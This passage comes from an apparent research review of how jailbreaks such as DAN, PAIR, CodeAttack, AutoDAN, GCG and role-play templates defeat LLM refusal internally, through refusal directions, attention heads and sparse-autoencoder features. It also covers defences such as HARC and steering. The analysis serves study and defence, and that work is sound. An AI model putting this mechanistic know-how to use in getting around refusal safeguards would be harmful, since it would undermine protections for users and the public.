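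PAIR's success is hard to explain with a single direction. Arditi and colleagues' steering results suggest that the strength of the refusal direction determines whether a model refuses. If so, a prompt that activates it strongly should fail, but these PAIR prompts succeeded. The activation might be too weak to cause a refusal, or the direction at layer 27 might no longer control the reply. Chua and colleagues measured activity along the directions but didn't test these explanations by steering the model on the PAIR prompts.

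Phrasing may also have distorted PAIR's harmfulness score. The harmful prompts used to find these directions came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from UltraChat, a collection of ordinary conversations, so the two sets differ in more than harm. Chua and colleagues suggest that PAIR's rewrites resemble educational or safety-minded questions, which would explain why they score as less harmful than harmless prompts. Alternatively, the direction may partly measure how closely a prompt resembles AdvBench's blunt commands, and PAIR's rewrites are not phrased that way.

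The map also looks different in Qwen2.5-7B, where DAN and PAIR prompts both have moderate to high scores on both directions. DAN prompts are closer than PAIR prompts to plain harmful requests. Only CodeAttack prompts are in the same place as before, among the harmless prompts.

### Coupling the two directions

If jailbreaks work by separating harmfulness from refusal, training a model to activate the two together should make it more robust. HARC, Chua and colleagues' defence, fine-tunes the model with this penalty on harmful prompts:

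L = max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

Here p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the prompt's hidden states and the two directions, measured at a different token for each, and m is a target of 0.5. A persona prompt with p_harm = 0.6 and p_ref = 0.1 has a penalty of 0 + 0.4, so training increases its refusal signal. On harmless prompts, the penalty applies when either similarity is above zero. HARC also applies a corresponding penalty during the reply, trains the model on examples of refusals and discourages changes to its answers on harmless prompts. On harmful prompts, the penalty raises each similarity separately without making one direction trigger the other, and Chua and colleagues describe the resulting coupling as indirect.

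Chua and colleagues measured attack success by having GPT-4o rate replies from 1 to 5 and rescaling the average to 0–1, so a score of 0.430 doesn't mean 43% of attempts succeeded. On Llama-3.1-8B, the mean score over four attacks fell from 0.430 to 0.092. PAIR's score fell from 0.470 to 0.060, but CodeAttack's fell only from 0.350 to 0.290. They use the map to explain the difference. CodeAttack prompts activate neither direction, so the penalty has little to amplify. After training, DAN and PAIR prompts had moved toward the plain harmful ones, while CodeAttack prompts stayed near the harmless ones.

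Experiments that removed parts of HARC weaken this support for the theory. Ordinary training on refusals, without any coupling, already lowered the mean to 0.157. In a closer comparison, adding the coupling penalties to a version that had everything else lowered PAIR from 0.180 to 0.060, a persuasion attack from 0.130 to 0.010 and CodeAttack from 0.390 to 0.290. In absolute terms, coupling helped almost as much against CodeAttack as against the attacks it should suit best, although the proportional drop was much smaller. On Llama-3.1-70B, the full method also cut CodeAttack from 0.688 to 0.242. The larger model may recognise more of the harm in code, which would fit the theory, but these scores don't test that.

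Coupling clearly leads to fewer refusals of harmless prompts than ordinary refusal training. On one test, Llama-3.1-8B refused 10.9% of harmless prompts before either kind of training, 23.9% after ordinary refusal training and 3.5% after HARC. Chua and colleagues didn't try attacks designed to defeat HARC, and a little further training on harmful examples undid it.

### How much depends on the layer and the token?

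Lin and colleagues found that the hidden states of successful jailbreaks move toward those of harmless prompts. The model could still be recognising the harm if the two results come from different tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, a DAN prompt looks harmful at the last instruction token but looks like an accepted request at the last prompt token. A researcher who read only the last prompt token would see a harmful request that now resembled a harmless one.

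Lin and colleagues read the last layer at the "last input text token", which could mean either position, and their results don't settle which. If they read the last prompt token, the acceptance direction should be roughly the reverse of the refusal direction, and refused requests should lie near the harmful anchors. But the plain requests that Vicuna-7B nearly always refuses are on average more than halfway from the harmful anchors to the harmless ones. So are the failed PAIR prompts in Llama-2-7B, though some of those failures may have been off-topic answers rather than refusals. Both results make more sense if the acceptance direction measures something other than whether the model will refuse, such as harmfulness or phrasing.

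Differences between layers don't resolve the disagreement either. Zhou and colleagues locate recognition of harm in the first few layers, but in the attribution-graph study, successful jailbreaks still resembled harmless prompts in those layers. The three-way probe could succeed there whether or not the model recognises the harm, because it only needs jailbreaks to differ from the other two classes of prompt.

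The two views may differ on personas, and on the persuasion prompts that Latent Guard caught, only because the studies read different tokens. That can't explain the results for PAIR and CodeAttack in Llama-3.1-8B, which score low on harmfulness even at the last instruction token, where Zhao and colleagues found that harm shows most clearly. Unless their phrasing explains the low scores, the model doesn't represent these prompts as harmful until it starts to answer.

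## Do all jailbreaks work through the same internal mechanism?

Personas, rewrites and code disguises change a model's hidden states differently along the harmfulness and refusal directions, which suggests that they work in different ways. But Ball and colleagues found that a vector taken from one type of jailbreak can stop other types that look nothing like the first. Part of the disagreement is over what counts as a mechanism, because attacks could share the step at which the model fails to refuse but reach it in different ways.

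### One attack's vector can stop another's

Ball and colleagues applied 25 types of jailbreak to 352 harmful requests and studied four chat models. For each type they computed a jailbreak vector, the average change in the hidden state when the jailbreak is added to a request:

v = mean of (h(request with jailbreak) − h(same request without it))

Each jailbreak prompt is paired with its own plain request, so the topic of the request largely cancels out.

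Vectors for different jailbreak types mostly had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 with each other. If each vector has length 1 and is the sum of a component shared by all types and one unique to its type, with all the components at right angles, then the similarity between two vectors equals the squared length of the shared component. Under these assumptions, a similarity of 0.5 means that half of each vector's squared length is shared and half is specific to the type of attack.

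The overlap also affects behaviour. Subtracting one jailbreak type's vector while the model ran stopped most jailbreaks of other types that had previously succeeded, far more than subtracting the random control vector did. In the version published in March 2026, Ball and colleagues stress that this works even when the types have little similarity in meaning, and suggest that diverse jailbreaks may exploit a common mechanism.

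But the common part could be a result of the jailbreaks' success instead of its cause. For any jailbreak that works, the vector is computed by comparing prompts the model answers with prompts it refuses, so it includes the difference between the model's state when it is about to answer and its state when it is about to refuse, whatever produced that difference. Subtracting the vector should therefore push the model back toward refusal on almost any jailbreak, even if each one worked through a different mechanism.

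Ball and colleagues suggest that jailbreaks may share a common cause, which is that they make a request seem less harmful to the model. Most types lowered the request's score on the direction they used to measure harmfulness, but the types that lowered it most weren't reliably the most successful. This could be because the model stops refusing below some threshold, after which a further drop makes no difference. A bigger problem is that they measured harmfulness at the tag that closes the user's turn, and Zhao and colleagues found that hidden states after the user's text tend to reflect whether the model will refuse. A low score there may partly mean that the model is about to comply.

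### Signs of success that don't carry over

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They built 10,800 jailbreak attempts from 300 harmful requests and 35 attack methods, ran them on five open models and had an automated judge label each reply. They trained probes on the hidden states of the prompt's final token, averaged over all layers, to predict whether an attempt would succeed. Half the attempts in each dataset were successes, so guessing would score 50%.

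Kirch and colleagues conclude that different jailbreaks exploit different features of the prompt. On new prompts from attack methods seen in training, their probes were more than 80% accurate for two Llama 3 models and Ministral-8B, and at least 70% accurate for Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-7B. When they trained the probes on nine of the ten most successful methods and tested them on the tenth, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and often below chance. Accuracy was consistently higher only for Ministral, which they describe as having no explicit safety fine-tuning.

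Steering the models with the probes could either increase or decrease their compliance with harmful requests, and non-linear probes had larger and more reliable effects than linear ones.

The probes' failure to transfer to new jailbreak methods is weaker evidence for separate mechanisms than it looks. Success rates varied widely between methods (on Ministral, the median was 26% and the highest was over 90%), so a probe could score well on familiar methods by recognising the method and predicting its usual result, which wouldn't help with a new one. The judge also counted vague or incoherent replies as failed jailbreaks even if the model never refused, so a signal that the model is about to refuse would predict the labels imperfectly even if it were common to every attack. Kirch and colleagues accept that there may be universal features their probes can't detect.

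The two papers can both be right. For example, a model might refuse whenever its harm signal minus its compliance signal is above 1. A plain harmful request has a harm signal of 3 and a compliance signal of 0, so the model refuses. Attack A lowers the harm signal to 0.5. Attack B leaves it at 3 but raises the compliance signal to 2.5. Both attacks reduce the difference to 0.5, so the model complies. Adding 1 to the difference restores refusal in both cases, which is roughly Ball and colleagues' result. But a probe trained on attack A learns to predict success from a low harm signal, so it wrongly predicts that attack B will fail, as in Kirch and colleagues' tests.

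### Which parts of the model do the attacks affect?

Attention in each layer is split into heads, which work in parallel and each carry their own information between tokens. In *JailbreakScope* (USENIX Security 2026), which began as *JailbreakLens* (2024), He, Wang and colleagues looked for the heads and MLPs that matter most for refusal in five Llama and Vicuna models. The study covers seven attacks: GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, DeepInception, ReNeLLM, CodeChameleon and GPTFuzz. ReNeLLM rewrites a request and nests it in an ordinary task, CodeChameleon recasts a request as code completion, and GPTFuzz mutates templates written by people.

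For each head and MLP, He and colleagues calculated how much its output directly favours a refusing word over an agreeing one:

refusal score = contribution to "Sorry" − contribution to "Sure"

Only a few attention heads had much effect. In Llama-2-7B, one head in layer 21 (the refusal head) contributed most to refusing harmful requests, and one in layer 26 (the affirmation head) contributed most to agreeing to harmless ones. The table shows how active these two heads are under each attack. A value of 1 is the head's normal level, measured on harmful requests for the refusal head and on harmless requests for the affirmation head.

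| Prompts (Llama-2-7B) | Affirmation head | Refusal head |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmless | 1.00 | −0.08 |
| Plain harmful | −0.02 | 1.00 |
| DeepInception | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| ReNeLLM | 1.00 | 0.38 |
| CodeChameleon | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| GCG | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| PAIR | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| GPTFuzz | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| AutoDAN | 0.02 | 0.76 |

He et al. report that attacks generally all suppress refusal and strengthen affirmation to some degree. These numbers fit that pattern for DeepInception, ReNeLLM and CodeChameleon. However, GCG and PAIR activate the affirmation head but leave the refusal head at full strength, while GPTFuzz and AutoDAN weaken the refusal head and barely affect the affirmation head. An attack's effects also vary by model. ReNeLLM reduces the refusal head's strength to 0.38 in Llama-2-7B but leaves it at 1.00 in Vicuna-7B.

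With some of these jailbreaks, the model starts to refuse, opening its reply with an apology, and then answers. He et al. tracked one such AutoDAN reply token by token and found that the refusal head was strongly active at first, then less active as the answer began. When they applied the logit lens to a PAIR prompt, refusal words remained the top-ranked tokens through the last layer. The refusal may control only the opening words, which could help explain why PAIR prompts in Chua et al.'s map activate the refusal direction and still succeed. However, that map comes from a different Llama model, and nobody has checked whether that model's replies to PAIR prompts also begin with a refusal.

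He and colleagues also trained probes on harmful and safe prompts and applied them to the jailbreaks. The more confidently a probe classified a jailbreak as safe, the further the two heads had shifted toward affirmation, with correlations from 0.64 in Vicuna-7B to 0.79 in Llama-2-7B. They interpret this as a link between making a harmful prompt look safe in the model's hidden states and disrupting its refusal circuit. But they chose the words in the refusal score by decoding the probe's own direction, so the two measures were likely to correlate. Because that direction decodes to "Sure" and "Sorry", it may also track the upcoming reply more than the prompt's harmfulness. The refusal score is also calculated from each head's contribution, without testing what happens when someone changes the head.

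### The fewest changes that restore refusal

In *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) doubt that one explanation covers every jailbreak. Their method, LOCA, explains one successful jailbreak prompt at a time by searching for the smallest set of internal changes that makes the model refuse it.

LOCA relies on a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a hidden state into a few active features out of a large dictionary. Each feature has its own direction, and researchers can often interpret it by looking at the text that activates it. LOCA runs the plain request and the jailbreak, pairs up their tokens and estimates the benefit of copying one feature at one token from the plain run into the jailbreak run:

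estimated change in D = (slope of D along the feature) × (plain value − jailbreak value)

D, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's first-word probabilities differ from those after the plain request. If raising a feature by 1 would lower D by about 0.2, and the feature is 3 units stronger in the plain run, copying its value from that run should lower D by about 0.6. LOCA makes the change with the largest estimated reduction in D, recalculates the estimates and repeats, up to 20 times.

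Kumar and Ahuja tested LOCA on jailbreaks from Kirch and colleagues' dataset in four Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of six to eight changes to the hidden states in an early layer were enough to make the model refuse. In Gemma-3-27B, it took about nine changes, and they worked only from layer 36 onward. Two earlier methods, which average over tokens and choose all their changes at once, generally failed even with 20.

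Which tokens are useful to change depends on the layer. At layer 3 of Llama-3.1-8B, LOCA mostly changed tokens in the user's text. By layer 15, it mostly changed punctuation and the template markers after the text. This is consistent with the model using the user's words to work out how to respond, then gathering the result near the end of the prompt, where it computes the first word of the reply.

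One case study examined an AutoDAN prompt asking how to obtain firearms illegally. Restoring refusal at layer 11 took two changes, first strengthening a feature that responds to harmful requests and then weakening one that responds to harmless requests for code. So this jailbreak seems to have hidden some of the harm and added a misleading sign of harmlessness. The layer 3 result was harder to interpret, because the last of the five changes LOCA needed there restored refusal by strengthening a feature that seemed to represent harmless questions. Kumar and Ahuja think they probably misread that feature.

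LOCA counts a reply as a refusal when its first word matches the first word of the model's reply to the plain request. *JailbreakScope* shows that a model can open with a refusal and then comply, so this measure may count some jailbreaks as stopped when they aren't. Kumar and Ahuja use it because generating a full reply after every change takes a lot of compute, and they list it as something to improve.

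A small number of changes also doesn't imply a common mechanism, because LOCA picks new changes for every prompt. Six could be enough each time even if they were never the same six. The case study makes a single cause look unlikely for that prompt, but it can't show how often jailbreaks differ from one another.

### Where role-play breaks the link

In *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026) studied role-play attacks in more detail. They put harmful requests from two benchmarks into four role-play templates and wrote a harmless counterpart to each request with the same topic, form and requested output. Across four Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, average refusal rates ranged from 41% to 99% on plain requests but were 10% or less under role-play.

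At each layer they subtracted the average hidden state of the harmless partners from that of the harmful requests. They did this once for plain requests, giving a reference r, and once under role-play, giving δ. The score is the share of the original contrast that survives:

ρ = (δ · r) / (r · r)

If r is (4, 0) and δ is (3, 1), the score is 12/16, or 0.75. A score of 1 means role-play leaves the contrast along r at its original strength, and a score of 0 means role-play removes the contrast along r entirely.

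Chowdhury and colleagues computed this score over the tokens of the request and again over the markers that open the model's turn. For AdvBench requests that three models refused until role-play was added, the later layers kept 0.75 to 0.80 of the contrast at the request but only 0.09 to 0.14 at the opening markers. They call this drop "safety-relay attenuation". It is close to the pattern expected from Zhao and colleagues' two token positions when a jailbreak leaves the harm visible but prevents refusal.

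When the model still refused under role-play, the score where the reply begins was 0.26 to 0.30. Role-play therefore removes most of the contrast at that position even when it fails, and somewhat more when it succeeds. The comparison is flawed because the Llama and Qwen models received a short system message with the plain requests but not with the role-play prompts. However, Gemma showed the same pattern with no system message in either condition, so the message can't be the whole explanation.

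Interventions give stronger evidence that the states where the reply begins matter. Adding back the missing contrast restored refusal in up to 100% of cases at the best settings, though Chowdhury and colleagues built and tested this repair on the same requests. In later experiments, they fixed the settings in advance and used new requests. Removing the effect of a template's fictional scenario by steering still reduced harmful compliance in every model. But it also raised refusals of the paired harmless requests by 33.5 percentage points in Llama and 87.4 in Gemma, so much of what it restored was a general tendency to refuse.

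Different parts of a role-play prompt also act through different parts of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, Chowdhury and colleagues replaced the outputs of three attention heads in layer 15 with those the heads produced without the scenario, and harmful compliance fell by 56.2 points. For the instructions that follow the request, the most influential site was an MLP in layer 10, where the same kind of replacement cut compliance by 33.3 points. Random groups of heads didn't reproduce the effects of the selected heads. Neither result shows that these sites cause the weaker contrast where the reply begins, and tests of how the sites connect to later layers were inconclusive.

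### One bottleneck or several?

These studies suggest that jailbreaks work through several mechanisms whose effects converge late in the prompt. Changing hidden states near the start of the reply restores refusal for many attacks, whether the change uses another attack's jailbreak vector, a few features chosen by LOCA or the contrast that role-play removes. Many attacks can therefore be countered at the end of the prompt, but this doesn't show that they share a cause, and evidence from earlier in the process points to differences between attacks, between models and even between parts of one prompt.

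Some jailbreaks succeed without switching off the model's refusal signal. In Llama-2-7B, for example, GCG and PAIR leave the main refusal head fully active. In all successful attacks, the tendency to answer seems to eventually outweigh the tendency to refuse, sometimes only after the reply has begun.

Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, found that these two tendencies compete in an attack that exploits a model's tendency to continue text. This is a clear case of Wei and colleagues' competing objectives. They switched off individual attention heads in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, and called a head a safety head if the attack then succeeded more often, or a continuation head if it succeeded less often. Amplifying three safety heads in Llama-2-7B cut the attack's success rate on AdvBench from 16.0% to 4.4%.

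The safety heads do different jobs in Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Deng and colleagues used Zhao and colleagues' reply-inversion test, in which the model should give an agreeable answer if a request is harmful. In Llama-2-7B, amplifying the heads raised the share of harmful requests the model identified from 89.0% to 96.2%, and removing them cut it to 51.5%, so these heads seem to help recognise harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing them changed nothing, while amplifying them cut the share from 97.1% to 44.6%. Heads that promote refusing words would have this effect, since a refusal is the wrong answer to a harmful request in this test. The same attack can therefore face heads that help recognise harm in one model and heads that promote refusal in another.

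Attack families also differ in how often they transfer between models. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2026) found that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than ones that hide the request in a cipher. Making two models' representations more alike, by training one on the other's replies to harmless prompts, increased transfer. The paper attributes this to natural-language attacks exploiting features many models share, whereas ciphers depend on the quirks of a particular model.
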